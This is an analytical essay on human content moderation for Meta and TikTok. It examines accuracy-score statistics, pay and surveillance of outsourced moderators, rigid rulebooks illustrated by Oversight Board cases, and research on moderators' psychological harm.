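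A moderator can have a high accuracy score overall and still often disagree with the auditor on difficult posts. If 80 per cent of a queue is obvious and the auditor always agrees with the moderator on those posts, the moderator can score 95 per cent overall with only 75 per cent agreement on the difficult ones.

### Fifty decisions a week

The size of the sample creates a separate problem. Take a moderator whose true agreement rate is exactly 95 per cent, so that an auditor who checked everything would disagree with one decision in 20. If the auditor checks 50, two disagreements give a score of 96 per cent and three give 94 per cent. The moderator therefore misses the target with three or more. Treating the audited decisions as independent, the chance of exactly *k* disagreements is

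P(*k*) = C(50, *k*) × 0.05^*k* × 0.95^(50 − *k*)

where C(50, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* decisions out of 50. This gives 7.7 per cent for none, 20.2 per cent for one and 26.1 per cent for two. Together these come to 54 per cent, so the moderator falls below the target in the other 46 per cent of weeks by chance alone. With 60 audited decisions the figure drops to 35 per cent, mostly because three disagreements in 60 give exactly 95 per cent and count as a pass.

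The next table repeats the calculation for other moderators. It includes a 98 per cent target because Facebook set that target for Cognizant's Tampa office, which regularly missed it, according to Creative Loafing Tampa.

| True agreement rate | Weeks below a 95% target | Weeks below a 98% target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 89% | 97% |
| 92% | 77% | 92% |
| 95% | 46% | 72% |
| 98% | 8% | 26% |
| 99% | 1% | 9% |

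The score separates a moderator at 90 per cent accuracy from one at 98 per cent fairly well, but it works badly in the range where most of the Phoenix staff probably were. Auditors would have to check more than half of a moderator's 1,500 decisions for the week to estimate that person's accuracy to within a percentage point, with 95 per cent confidence.

The same audits gave Facebook a much more precise measure of how often moderators across the Cognizant site agreed with their auditors. A thousand moderators with 50 audited decisions each make a weekly sample of 50,000, which has a margin of error of about a quarter of a point. The site usually scored in the high 80s or low 90s, and its score was about 92 when Newton wrote. If every moderator there had a true agreement rate of 92 per cent, 77 per cent of them would have missed the target in any given week. Cognizant could hardly dismiss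 them all, so the target must have left managers with wide discretion over whom to pursue.

Requiring several misses in a row removes much of the luck. A moderator at TikTok's London office told Gebrekidan that the company put people on a performance improvement plan after they scored below 90 per cent at least three times running. With the Phoenix target and sample, a moderator with a true accuracy rate of 98 per cent would miss the target three times in a row about once in 43 years on average, while one at exactly 95 per cent would do so after about 17 weeks.

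### What the score rewards

A moderator who wants to keep the job has to predict the auditor's decision. Usually that means applying the rules carefully, because the auditor is trying to do the same. The two aims can conflict when the moderator has a reason to doubt the usual reading of a post. A moderator who thinks a threat is probably a joke, but expects the auditor to take it literally, protects their accuracy score by removing it. Thinking longer about the friendship between the two users doesn't improve the score unless the auditor will consider it too.

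Moderators also gain by disputing auditors' marks against them. In Phoenix they called a successful dispute "getting the point back". When auditors check 50 decisions, each is worth two percentage points, so one reversal turns a failing 94 into a passing 96. For the moderator with a true accuracy rate of 95 per cent, nearly half of all failing weeks involve exactly three disagreements, and winning one dispute would turn any of those weeks into a pass. Moderators therefore had reason to dispute every mark against them, and they filed so many disputes that Cognizant began to require a subject matter expert's approval first.

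A former quality assurance worker whom Newton calls Randy said that moderators had tried to intimidate him into changing a ruling five or six times in a year. Some waited by his car and threatened to beat him up, and he began to bring a concealed gun to work. Cognizant said that this broke its policy and that it would have stepped in if it had known.

Moderators who missed the target got coaching and a remedial programme, though three former moderators called this a pretext for pushing people out of their jobs. Some took their disputes to Facebook for a final ruling, but Newton's sources said Facebook did not always answer before Cognizant dismissed the moderator.

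Disputes do some good because they make two people look at a post again. But they start from the moderator's score, not the user's complaint, and Newton does not report that a won dispute changed anything for the user. The London moderators had a similar system, in which quality analysts settled disagreements. One moderator, Julius, told Gebrekidan that such cases had recently begun to count automatically towards an improvement plan, and he called the back-and-forth over them a waste of everyone's time.

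He also said that a colleague who did 0.2 per cent better might get a bonus that he would miss. If the gap was in accuracy, it was almost no evidence that the colleague was more accurate. Two moderators with true rates near 95 per cent would each need about 90,000 audited decisions before a difference of 0.2 points could be distinguished from chance.

### Pay since Phoenix

Cognizant left content moderation after Newton's reports and put the loss at 6,000 jobs and at least $240 million in revenue. The practices he described continued elsewhere. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism has spoken to around 100 moderators and other safety workers in 12 countries. Its *My two years reporting on Big Tech's hidden scandal* (2025) reports that nearly all moderators' pay varied with their performance and that bonuses could make up a quarter of it. Opinions about the performance targets differed by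 company and team. Many moderators thought they were attainable, others thought they were unsustainable, and several had lost their jobs for missing them.

TBIJ and the Guardian also investigated an office in Accra, Ghana, where about 150 people moderate content for Meta. They work for Majorel, which Teleperformance now owns. The table compares the Guardian's figures for Accra, as MyJoyOnline reported them, with figures for three other offices.

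| Office and period | Base pay | What depended on the targets | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix, Cognizant for Facebook, 2019 | $28,800 a year | The job, below 95% accuracy | Newton |
| Bogotá, Teleperformance for TikTok, 2022 | $254 a month | That month's bonus, after a disciplinary notice | Bureau of Investigative Journalism |
| London, TikTok, 2025 | £23,000–25,000 a year | Pay and bonus; the job, after three low scores | Gebrekidan |
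| Accra, Majorel for Meta, 2025 | About £64 a month | Bonuses | MyJoyOnline |

None of these investigations used a random sample of moderators. People who talk to journalists, unions or lawyers may have had worse experiences than their colleagues, so their accounts are better evidence that a practice exists than of how common it is.

Moderators' pay in Ghana is in dispute. Contracts that the Guardian saw set a base wage of about 1,300 cedis a month, plus performance bonuses whose upper range came to about 4,900 cedis (£243). Whether or not the second figure includes the base, roughly three-quarters of a top earner's pay would depend on performance, far more than the quarter TBIJ mentions. Teleperformance says monthly pay is about ten times the minimum wage for Ghanaian moderators and 16 times for those from abroad, including allowances and language premiums that it says it pays automatically.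 If so, a much smaller share of pay depends on performance, which a few pay slips could confirm or refute.

Foxglove's *Meta has transplanted Facebook content moderation to Ghana* (2025) says that some targets allowed just 20 seconds for a video and that workers could not tell how managers calculated the bonus. Foxglove, a British legal campaign group, had a stake in the matter because it was preparing a case against the companies and raising money for it. Much of the press coverage also drew on Foxglove's account. In eNCA's *Lawyers probe 'dire' conditions for Meta content moderators in Ghana*, for example, Foxglove's co-director argues that low base pay pushes moderators to look at more and more content.

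If a bonus requires both 95 per cent accuracy and a fixed number of items, moderators have an incentive not to spend extra time on hard posts. A moderator who spends five more minutes on one will certainly review fewer items, but there is only about a one in 30 chance that an auditor will check that decision, based on the Phoenix figures of 50 audits in 1,500 decisions.

### Monitoring and secrecy

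Vendors that bill by the hour have to track their moderators' time. Miguel clicked a browser extension before each break to show Cognizant that he had left his desk. Mark Davidson, Facebook's head of vendor management, called this standard in this type of industry. Moderators in Accra must log every activity, including trips to the bathroom, according to Foxglove. The utilisation score in London also tracked working time, although many of the people it measured worked for TikTok itself rather than for a vendor.

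Phoenix moderators also had to leave their phones in lockers and could not have pens or paper at their desks, in case they wrote down users' personal details. Non-disclosure agreements barred all of Newton's interviewees from discussing their work for Facebook, or even acknowledging that Facebook was Cognizant's client. Protecting users is a good reason for the desk rules but a weaker one for agreements this broad. The companies said the agreements protected moderators from angry users, though moderators said they also shielded the companies from criticism.

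In 2019, Facebook contractors asked for changes to these agreements so they could talk to outside therapists about what they saw, according to Axios' *Facebook's contractor mill under the microscope* (2019). Meta now says that moderators may discuss their jobs with doctors and counsellors, and some aspects with family. But moderators in Accra told Wilmot and Hall (2025), in *Suicide attempts, sackings and a vow of silence*, that they had instructions not to tell anyone, even their families, that they moderated Meta's content.

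Immigration status can add to the pressure. Many of the Accra moderators had come from other countries, and some told lawyers they had stayed silent because they feared having to return to conflict zones. In a study for the Left group in the European Parliament, researchers held focus groups with moderators at Telus and Accenture in Germany and at an unnamed vendor in Portugal. In its account of the study, the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre lists migrant visas and non-disclosure agreements among the things that shield platforms from accountability.

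Outsourced moderators' jobs also depend on the client keeping the contract. Gebrekidan (2024), who later studied TikTok's London staff, was one of 260 moderators who lost their jobs at Sama in Nairobi, where she moderated Facebook. She writes that Meta ended Sama's contract without warning in January 2023. The work later moved to Accra, where, according to Foxglove, Majorel warned moderators that Meta could end that contract too. When the client can leave, a moderator who complains about a target risks colleagues' jobs as well as their own.

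### Language mismatch

Outsourcing should make it easier to match posts with people who understand them, an argument Facebook has used. Davidson told Newton that American moderators were more likely to have the cultural context for bullying and hate speech in the United States, which often depend on local slang. The same reasoning applies to every other country.

In practice, moderators have often reviewed content in languages they don't know well. Khalid, one of TikTok's first London moderators for his language, told Gebrekidan that Portuguese moderators with little or no knowledge of it had previously handled its videos with translation tools. TikTok then hired native speakers in London, but later closed their team and gave the work to vendors, many of them based in Portugal. Khalid ended up moderating live streams in English. Worldcrunch's *Facebook moderators, 'the clandestine guardians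 of what a contemporary network puts out.'* reports that Facebook moderators have also used online translators, and describes them deleting up to 1,500 items in a shift.

A translation tool may be enough for a plain insult or an advertisement for drugs, but it is least reliable for irony, slang and coded abuse, where a decision depends most on context. Translation also uses some of the handling time, so a moderator who cannot read a post has less time to think about it than a colleague who can. According to TBIJ's *What is content moderation?* (2024), wrongful removals and missed harmful posts are a particular problem in languages other than English, where companies typically spend less. Agreement scores may not reveal these errors, because an auditor who relies on the same translation will tend to make the same mistake.

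### Outsourcing or direct employment

The main arguments for outsourcing are reach and speed. Facebook's vice-president of operations, Ellen Silver, wrote in 2018 that contract labour let the company work around the clock in more than 50 languages from more than 20 sites. Accenture had about 300 workers moderating Facebook's content in 2015 and about 3,000 in 2016. A platform that hired all its own moderators would need offices and payrolls in each country, and could not shrink them as easily when there was less content to review. Former Facebook employees told the New York Times that outsourcing was also cheaper and brought tax and regulatory advantages.

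Hiring moderators quickly can lower the quality of their work. Izabela Dziugiel, a counsellor at Accenture's Warsaw office, said she had told managers in 2018 that they were hiring people ill-prepared for the job. A company can also cover many languages with its own staff, which weakens the case for outsourcing to gain reach. TikTok's London office came to handle more than 70 language markets, though Khalid's story shows that it did not always have a fluent moderator for each language.

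Platforms also defend the pay and conditions they offer through vendors. Facebook told Newton that it paid contractors at least 20 per cent above the minimum wage at all its review sites and provided full healthcare. Meta says its contracts now require vendors to pay above the industry standard in each market. When Newton visited Phoenix at Facebook's invitation, five volunteers told him that they felt safe and supported, and one preferred the job to his last one, at Walmart. Their boss was beside them, so this is weak evidence of general satisfaction, but for some workers the realistic alternative was another low-paid service job.

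Critics, including Barrett, want platforms to employ moderators directly. They often compare the $28,800 that Cognizant paid moderators with the $240,000 that the median Facebook employee earned in salary, bonuses and stock. That comparison exaggerates what a moderator would gain, since a company that hired moderators would not have to pay them like engineers. TikTok's London moderators earned less than the London Living Wage of £28,860. Many of them worked for TikTok directly but still had hourly targets, accuracy scores and tracked breaks.

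Direct employment would not by itself give moderators more time to think. For *Content Moderation Futures*, Blackwell (2025) ran workshops with 33 moderation professionals from technology companies and civil society, and blames failures partly on chronic underinvestment in user safety. Underinvestment can leave an in-house team short of resources as easily as a vendor. Direct employment would help most with problems that come from working for a client. Moderators could question a rule without a manager worrying about the client relationship, and a platform could not end their jobs simply by letting a contract lapse.

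A platform could fix much of the scoring system without changing who employs the moderators. It could use the weekly audits to judge sites and wait for several months of data before judging individuals. Its own policy staff could rule on disputed decisions and correct the action taken on the post as well as the score. It could audit difficult posts more heavily than obvious ones. Most of the cost would be for auditors, and a vendor with capped fees has little reason to pay for them unless the contract requires it.

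## How written rules replace case-by-case judgement

An auditor can mark a moderator's decision right or wrong only if there is an agreed answer to compare it with. Platforms try to supply that answer in writing. Besides its public policies, Meta gives moderators internal documents, such as the Implementation Standards and the Known Questions, which define terms and explain how to apply them. With this guidance, a moderator who has 20 seconds can sort a post into a category, which is quicker than deliberating over context, reasons and alternatives.

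### Matching a post to a category

Moderators open an item, look for the rule that fits, pick a label and move on. The Weizenbaum Institute's *Within and Without* bases this description on three and a half months of fieldwork in India and 38 interviews with moderators, vendors, trade unions and others. Moderators often had a few seconds to allow or delete a post, and needed to know the client's manuals well to do it.

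Written rules of this kind can work as a decision tree, a fixed series of questions in which each answer leads to another question or to a label. In *Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022), the Oversight Board quotes Meta's policy on dangerous organisations. Laid out as a tree, the policy would look roughly like this:

1. Does the post refer to a person or group that Meta has listed as dangerous? If not, the policy doesn't apply.
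2. Does the post praise, support or represent them? If not, it stays up.
3. Could it instead be reporting on them, condemning them or discussing them neutrally? If not, it comes down.
4. Has the user made that purpose clear? If so, the post stays up. If the purpose is ambiguous, it comes down.

The last step replaces the moderator's judgement with a rule. If nothing in a post makes clear that it is journalism, the default is to remove it, even if the moderator is fairly sure that it is. Meta told the Board that it prefers moderators not to infer intent, because this helps to reduce "subjectivity, bias, and inequitable enforcement".

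The decision tree works best when everything relevant is on the screen. A reply that says "do it" could be encouragement or incitement, depending on the comment above it. A threat reads differently if the same account has been pursuing the same person for months. Some posts make sense only to people who followed last week's local news. The meaning of a gesture can also depend on the country. Stenzel and colleagues mention one that signals approval in some places but in Brazil is about as rude as a raised middle finger is in Germany.

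Moderators also have a limited set of choices. TBIJ lists deleting a post, restricting it or leaving it up, none of which lets a moderator indicate that they need to know more. A moderator at Meta can pass a job on, but that takes time and, as the Cognizant moderators found, a manager may discourage it.

### Sixteen moderators in India

In *To let content be or not be*, Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) studied how moderators decide under these conditions. They interviewed 16 moderators in India in depth, and Chatterjee also watched moderators at work through screen sharing. They analysed the interview answers as sensemaking, a term from organisational research for how people settle on a workable reading of an unclear situation.

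The moderators routinely received about 1,500 items in an eight-hour shift, according to University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). Chatterjee puts the time for each at 15 to 20 seconds. These figures are consistent, since 1,500 items in eight hours leave 19 seconds each without breaks, or 17 with an hour of breaks. TikTok's moderators in London had slightly longer, at 21 seconds.

Moderators commonly saved time by dealing first with items they could assess quickly and leaving complicated ones unresolved. They were also more likely to use automated tools that remove flagged words or phrases, because this was faster than assessing the content themselves. Moderators can put off complicated items only if the software lets them choose or skip what they review, and Meta's system assigns each moderator the job at the top of a queue.

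The design of the moderation tool also affected decisions. On some platforms, removing a post took two steps and reducing its visibility took four, so moderators were more likely to remove it. If each step takes two seconds, reducing visibility takes four seconds longer, about a fifth of the time available for the item. Enforcement can therefore be harsher than the platform's policy calls for.

These moderators judged posts from the United States, South America, Europe and the Middle East. Chatterjee says that the shortcuts left harmful posts online, and that moderators removed posts that were innocent in context. Distance from the events and slang of another continent probably made such mistakes more likely. But interviews can't show how often the mistakes happened, or separate the effect of distance from that of haste. To do that, researchers could give the same moderators posts from India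 and from abroad, at several speeds, and compare their decisions with those of local experts.

In *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed*, an article for a general audience, Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas propose rulebooks that moderators can consult quickly, separate queues for each type of violation, and the same number of steps for every action. The last proposal is the most convincing because it would remove a reason to prefer deletion. It would also save time if the platform shortened the longer procedure. Separate queues would spare moderators from searching the whole rulebook, but a moderator looking only for bullying might overlook a threat.

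### Two removals and no reasons

In January 2022 an Urdu-language newspaper in Hyderabad, India, reported on its Facebook page that the Taliban had announced the reopening of schools and colleges for girls and women. A user clicked "report post" but never completed the complaint, and the click triggered a classifier that sent the post for review. An Urdu-speaking moderator removed it that day as praise of a terrorist organisation, and Meta restricted the account of the page's administrator. The administrator appealed, and a second Urdu-speaking moderator reached the same decision.

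Five weeks later, after the Oversight Board had selected the case, Meta restored the post and accepted that its exception for news reporting applied. Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but can decline its wider recommendations.

The mistake may have come from the internal guidance rather than a bad translation, since both moderators knew the language. Under the Known Questions, moderators were to treat a post as praise if it "makes people think more positively about" a listed group. News that the Taliban would let girls return to school arguably does that, even if the report is accurate and the promise doubtful. Meta admitted that the guidance didn't define "reporting on". Moderators therefore had a very broad instruction for the second question in the tree above and almost none for the third. The Board said it understood why they had gone wrong.

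This is still an inference, because Meta required moderators to record only a category, in this case praise of a dangerous organisation.

An auditor who sees only that category can't tell whether a moderator considered the reporting exception and rejected it, or never thought of it. Better guidance would help with the first mistake, and training or more time would help with the second. The moderator who reviewed the appeal had no reasoning to check either, so they could only sort the same post again by the same rules. A moderator who hasn't read a colleague's argument can't be swayed by it, but can still make the same mistake if both work from the same misleading definition.

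If moderators had to write a reason for every decision, and typing a sentence took 15 seconds, a 19-second decision would take 34 seconds. By the staffing equation, a platform would then need almost 80 per cent more moderators. It would be cheaper to have moderators tick the exceptions they had considered, and write a sentence only for a random sample of cases and whenever they remove a news outlet's post.

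The Board asked Meta to measure how accurately moderators applied the reporting exception and to find out why they made mistakes. In its response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Post from a News Outlet*, Meta committed to revising the Implementation Standards so that news reports could include positive statements about listed groups.

Temporary rule changes can lead moderators who decide from memory to make wrong decisions, even if they know the ordinary rule perfectly. For 12 days during the Taliban's takeover in August 2021, Meta reportedly let government figures call the group Afghanistan's official government without penalty. From late August until 3 September, users could reportedly post the Taliban's public statements even if they were not reporting on, condemning or neutrally discussing them.

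### Cross-check and the specialists

Meta's specialist teams can weigh context by applying what it calls escalation-only policies, which frontline moderators cannot use. One is the newsworthiness allowance, which can allow a post that breaks a rule to stay up because the public has an interest in seeing it. Another lets specialists follow the spirit of a rule rather than its wording. The category also covers every rule that Meta thinks needs additional context. A frontline moderator may therefore recognise that a post is newsworthy but have no authority to keep it up for that reason. Under the four tests for nominal review, frontline moderators are limited in authority as well as in information and time.

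Some posts reached the specialists through cross-check, a programme for prominent users that the Wall Street Journal made widely known in 2021. When moderators or software decided that an ordinary user's post broke the rules, Meta generally acted at once. If the post came from a user on the cross-check list, it stayed up and went to a regional team. If that team also found a violation, the specialists had to agree before Meta could remove the post. In late 2021 Meta added a second branch that selected posts by their content instead of their author.

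Decisions on listed users' posts took more than five days on average, according to the Oversight Board's *Policy advisory opinion on Meta's cross-check program*, published in 2022. That is about 22,500 times as long as the 19 seconds available in India. Much of it was probably waiting time, because the programme had a backlog, so the average is a poor measure of how long anyone spent thinking about a post. The posts stayed visible while they waited, which was when they were most likely to spread.

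It is also unclear how much the extra review improved decisions. A specialist who can consider news value and local politics ought to make fewer mistakes on hard cases, but Meta gave the Board no information showing that it tracked whether cross-check decisions were more accurate than ordinary ones.

Meta argued that extra review should go where a wrong removal does the most damage. It was then making about 100 million enforcement attempts a day, so even 99 per cent accuracy would have meant a million mistakes a day. Meta can't give every case to specialists, so some selection is reasonable. The Board objected that business partners and government leaders had clear criteria for joining the list for extra review, while journalists and civil society groups had a less obvious route. Meta said that for posts given this review, it generally prioritised preventing wrongful removals over limiting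 views of rule-breaking material, because of "the perception of censorship".

The Hyderabad newspaper had the largest circulation of any Urdu paper in India. Cross-check had once covered its page, but no longer did when the moderators removed the post. The Board thought the post would probably not have been removed if the paper had still been on the list for guaranteed review. Meta renamed this part of cross-check Secondary Sensitive Entity Review in April 2024.

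The Board takes even longer. It asked Meta 34 questions about the Taliban post and published its decision almost eight months after the newspaper shared the post. That pace suits cases that can improve a rule for everyone, but it does little to help a journalist reporting current news.

### The Pakistani parliament speech

In May 2023 a small news outlet in Pakistan posted a ten-minute video of a politician speaking in parliament. He said conditions would not improve until "50 generals, 50 politicians, 50 judges, 50 bureaucrats are hanged", according to Meta's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024). He compared the hangings to a supposed ancient Egyptian custom of sacrificing people to control the flooding of the Nile, and included himself among those who should be sacrificed. The outlet's caption repeated the line about hanging and said the speech had caused a strong reaction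 in the chamber.

According to the Oversight Board's *Reporting on Pakistani Parliament Speech* (2024), Meta's automated systems flagged an outlet's video post 45 times between June and September. Frontline moderators reviewed only two of those reports. The first moderator found no violation, but the second found that the post broke the policy on violence and incitement. Meta would probably have removed the post at that point if it had come from an ordinary account, but the outlet was in cross-check, so the video stayed up during further review. Meta's policy and subject specialists then found no violation, and the Board agreed.

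Meta's rules could support either moderator's decision. Read literally, a call to hang 200 people is a call for deadly violence, but Meta allowed such statements in posts meant to raise awareness, including news reports. At the time, this exception appeared only in the internal guidance. A moderator could therefore remove the video because of its words or leave it up because of who had posted it. The Board's account doesn't give either moderator's reasons, so we can't know whether this is why they disagreed.

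The specialists considered much more, including the fact that the outlet had shown the threat within a long speech about corruption, discrimination against the Baloch people and the military's lack of accountability. They also noted that the caption didn't endorse the politician, and that the outlet had no link to him and no record of inciting violence. Meta said it would have kept the video up as newsworthy even if the exception for awareness-raising had not applied.

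To take in all of this, a moderator would have to watch the video, which lasts ten minutes, or five at double speed. In the 19 seconds available in India, a moderator would see 3 per cent of it at normal speed and 6 per cent at double speed. Meta's two moderators may have had longer, but with a similar target they would have had to judge from the caption and a few moments of footage.

In *Public Comment on Oversight Board Case 2023-038-FB-MR (Pakistani Parliament Speech)*, Khan (2024) argued on behalf of the Digital Rights Foundation, a Pakistani group, that Meta should have taken the video down. Khan knew the country and had time to write a submission, so the moderator who also wanted to remove the video was not necessarily careless. The Board disagreed after consulting experts on language and culture, who said that Pakistani politicians often use provocative language to draw attention to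 an issue.

More time therefore doesn't guarantee agreement, even within the Board. The Oversight Board (2024) found that a documentary from Pakistan, which identified child victims of sexual abuse and murder in the 1990s, broke Meta's rules, but only a majority of members thought its news value justified keeping it up. The slower process has the advantage of leaving a written argument. Someone who thinks the Board misread the Pakistani speech can challenge its claim that the threat was figurative, but can challenge only the result of the two moderators' decisions.

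### Does consistency justify rigid rules?

There is a strong case for rigid rules, because thousands of people moderate for the same platform. If each relied on their own sense of what a post meant, the decision would depend on who reviewed it. Some moderators would also let political or ethnic prejudices influence them and treat users they disliked unfairly. Meta is reluctant to let moderators infer intent partly because it wants to prevent this.

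If rules achieve consistency, moderators who see the same post should usually agree, and by more than chance would produce. Suppose 5 per cent of posts in a queue break the rules. Two moderators who each remove 5 per cent of posts at random will agree 90.5 per cent of the time, mostly because both leave most posts alone. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

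Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the two moderators agree on 95 per cent of posts in this queue, kappa is 0.47, which researchers usually call moderate. If half the posts break the rules and each moderator removes half, 95 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.90. An accuracy score of 95 per cent can therefore reflect very different levels of agreement beyond chance, depending on the share of posts that break the rules.

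Tonneau and colleagues' annotators agreed only moderately about hate speech, though moderators with a detailed rulebook and weekly audits might agree more often. Meta could show whether its moderators do, but it gave only a partial answer when the Board asked how accurately they enforced the rule on praising dangerous groups. The cases that reach the Board are not a random sample, so they can show how rules fail but not how often.

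In one of those cases, moderators' decisions were almost perfectly consistent but wrong. In December 2021, a Croatian Facebook page posted an edited Pied Piper cartoon in which rats take over the city of Knin until a piper leads them into a tractor. Knin was the capital of a breakaway Serb territory in the 1990s. Croatian forces retook it in 1995, and some Serbs fled on tractors. Users reported the cartoon 397 times. About 40 Croatian-speaking moderators found that it broke no rule, and none of them escalated it, according to the Oversight Board's *Knin cartoon*. Meta eventually concluded that all of them had been wrong.

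Bad luck is unlikely to explain why all 40 moderators missed the violation. If each had independently had a 10 per cent chance of finding it, the probability that all would miss it is about 1.5 per cent. Their agreement is a little less striking than it looks, because a single decision to remove the cartoon would probably have ended the series. Still, so many identical decisions suggest that the moderators read the rule the same way. The cartoon never names Serbs, and the Board inferred that moderators thought the policy covered only explicit comparisons between an ethnic group and animals.

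Meta's policy staff first decided that the cartoon broke the spirit of the hate speech policy but not its letter, then decided that it broke the letter too. They had time and expertise, so mistakes in applying a rule cannot be blamed only on rushed moderators.

A shared mistake is easier to fix than 40 individual ones, because a single correction can be enough. The Board, for example, recommended telling moderators that the policy also covers implicit references to a group. But somebody has to notice the mistake first, and accuracy scores won't reveal it if the auditors make it too. Gan (2023) interviewed TikTok moderators for *Interpretation Makes All the Difference* and argues that company culture gives them further incentives to conform to guidelines and to norms about how to decide.

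Clearer wording does not always lead moderators to apply a rule correctly. The Oversight Board's *New Decision Highlights Lack of Clarity Around Rules on Content Containing Accusations* describes a case about an accusation of blasphemy in Pakistan, where such accusations can put people in danger. Meta's internal guidance explicitly protected the accused, but several moderators found no violation. Specialists found that the post broke the rules, but they saw it only after a separate Meta system flagged it, apparently once it had gone viral. The Board called for training better suited to places like Pakistan.

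Some rules, such as the exception for awareness-raising, build in context that a moderator would not otherwise have time to weigh. Deciding whether the Pakistani politician meant his words literally takes knowledge of the country, but it takes only seconds to see that a news outlet posted the video and that the caption didn't endorse him. The Board values the exception partly for this reason. Relying on such signs can lead to errors in both directions, since propagandists can pose as independent media, and an ordinary person who shares a threat to condemn it may not look like a reporter.

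The Oversight Board reports in *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* that people often tell it Meta has removed posts drawing attention to hate speech because software, and sometimes moderators, failed to distinguish them from the hate speech itself. In 2026, after two cases about videos of sexual harassment on public transport in India and Brazil, the Board was still asking Meta for broader exceptions for awareness-raising posts and clearer guidance to moderators on them, according to its *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*.

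## Psychological harm and its effect on the work

Moderators have to look at graphic violence to apply the rules on it. Many say that this has made them ill, and several research groups have measured their symptoms. The harm matters in itself, and it can also affect how well people check automated decisions, because a moderator who is exhausted, numb or unwilling to look may miss a classifier's mistake.

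### What the studies measured

Most of this research measures depression, general distress or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), a condition in which memories of a traumatic event keep intruding and the person avoids reminders of it. The current American diagnostic manual allows a PTSD diagnosis in people who saw such events only in pictures or video, if they did so repeatedly for work.

*I've Seen Enough* (Gauthier, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies, both with Microsoft funding. *Beyond Content Exposure* (Abdelkadir, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws on a survey of people who had moderated in Africa, mostly for Meta or TikTok, and on interviews with 15 of them. Some of its researchers had done the same job. *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* (Spence and DeMarco, 2025) reports a survey of moderators at one entertainment company. *Longitudinal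 comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* (Savio, Balammal and colleagues, 2025) followed staff of the vendor TaskUs, which also employs the researchers.

Two of the surveys used CORE-10, a set of ten questions about the past week. Each answer scores from 0 to 4, and a higher total means more distress.

| Study | Participants | Recruitment | Comparison group | Instrument | Result |
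|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier, international | 166 moderators in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines | Emails to contractors; $50 each | None | Questionnaires | 25.9% above the PTSD cut-off, 48.5% above the depression cut-off |
| Gauthier, US | 19 moderators near Seattle | Emails, social media, flyers; $200 each | 26 technology support workers and data labellers | Questionnaires and clinical interviews | 26.3% above the PTSD cut-off, 5.3% with PTSD at interview |
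| Abdelkadir | 134 current and former moderators in Africa | Flyers in moderators' online groups; $15 each | Spence and DeMarco's sample | CORE-10 | Average 21.9; 55% with moderate-to-severe or severe distress |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 of about 200 moderators at one company | Company staff passed on a link; unpaid | None | CORE-10 | Average 10.7; 24.4% in the moderate-to-severe range |
| Savio | 311 TaskUs moderators | Surveys by the employer | None | Secondary trauma scale, 10 to 50 | 21.1 at the start, 21.2 about a year later |

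The measured rate of PTSD depends heavily on the method of diagnosis. In the US study, five of the 19 moderators scored above the questionnaire's cut-off for probable PTSD, but trained interviewers found current PTSD in only one. The 166 international moderators had no interviews, so their 26 per cent is best read as the share with serious symptoms, not the share with the disorder. Gauthier and colleagues also report 47.8 per cent, which is the same 43 people as a share of the 90 who reported a qualifying trauma instead of all 166.

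Much of the gap in interviewer-rated PTSD symptoms between moderators and technology support workers seems to come from the rating procedure. Interviewers rated the moderators' symptoms as more severe by 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large by the usual conventions, but the moderators averaged only 5.6 on a scale that runs to 80. Interviewers rated symptoms only in people with a qualifying trauma. All 19 moderators had one, because their work counted as one, while only one of the 26 support workers did. The other 25 apparently entered the average as zeros. On the questionnaire, the two groups' PTSD scores did not differ significantly.

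Gauthier and colleagues also report that moderators were eight times as likely as support workers to have a current mood disorder, based on three cases among moderators and none among support workers. If the three cases were distributed at random among the 45 participants, all three would be moderators about 7 per cent of the time. Eleven moderators and seven support workers had had major depression at some point in their lives, but nobody assessed either group before they started their jobs. Hazardous drinking was more common among the support workers. The researchers say their results do not show that moderation causes mental illness.

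Moderators in Africa reported about twice as much distress as those at the entertainment company, a gap too large to be chance. The table's averages are more comparable than its percentages, because Spence and DeMarco's moderate-to-severe range apparently starts at a lower score. Part of the gap may come from recruitment through moderators' own groups, including union groups. The African sample also had more exposure, with two-thirds seeing distressing material several times a day, while the most common answer at the entertainment company was less than once a month. Half of the 89 moderators at that company who had moved from customer support said the change had improved their wellbeing. Many moderators in Africa had moved countries for the job and described expired work permits, low pay and sudden dismissal, any of which could cause distress without graphic content.

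Former TikTok moderators in Africa scored higher for distress than current ones, at 21.1 against 17.2. Abdelkadir and colleagues take this as a sign of lasting damage, but it could also be because distressed people leave sooner or because losing an income is distressing. Former moderators who had found other work scored about four points lower than those who had not. The researchers also say that 47 per cent of TikTok's moderators had moderate-to-severe or severe distress, but that is the share among former moderators only. Among current and former moderators together, it is 30 of 78, or 38 per cent.

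Of the 311 moderators studied at TaskUs, 131 had a third measurement. Their average score for secondary trauma, the stress of witnessing other people's suffering, went from 20.2 to 21.2, a rise small enough to be chance. The company offered every participant resilience training, so without a comparison group the result can't show that the training helped. TaskUs also screens applicants psychologically before hiring them. The researchers could not tell which of the other 180 moderators had left, ignored the survey or joined too late to take it. The published averages imply that these 180 had started with somewhat higher scores, about 21.8.

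### Diagnoses and lawsuits

In December 2024 the Guardian reported that more than 140 Facebook moderators in Kenya had been diagnosed with severe PTSD. The diagnoses were evidence in the moderators' case against Meta and Sama. A clinician's diagnosis is more informative about one person than a questionnaire score, but a collection of diagnoses does not establish prevalence, the share of all moderators who have a condition at a given time.

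To estimate prevalence, researchers need to know how many people they could have examined, and to choose among them without regard to their health. People join a lawsuit because they believe the job injured them. If exactly 140 people at an office had PTSD, they would be 54 per cent of a staff of 260, the number who lost their jobs at Sama in January 2023, but only 14 per cent of 1,000 people who had worked there over the years. The diagnoses are compatible with either share. It is also hard to tell from them whether graphic posts caused the illness or whether losing a job or living abroad without a valid permit did, which matters to a court that has to decide the cause.

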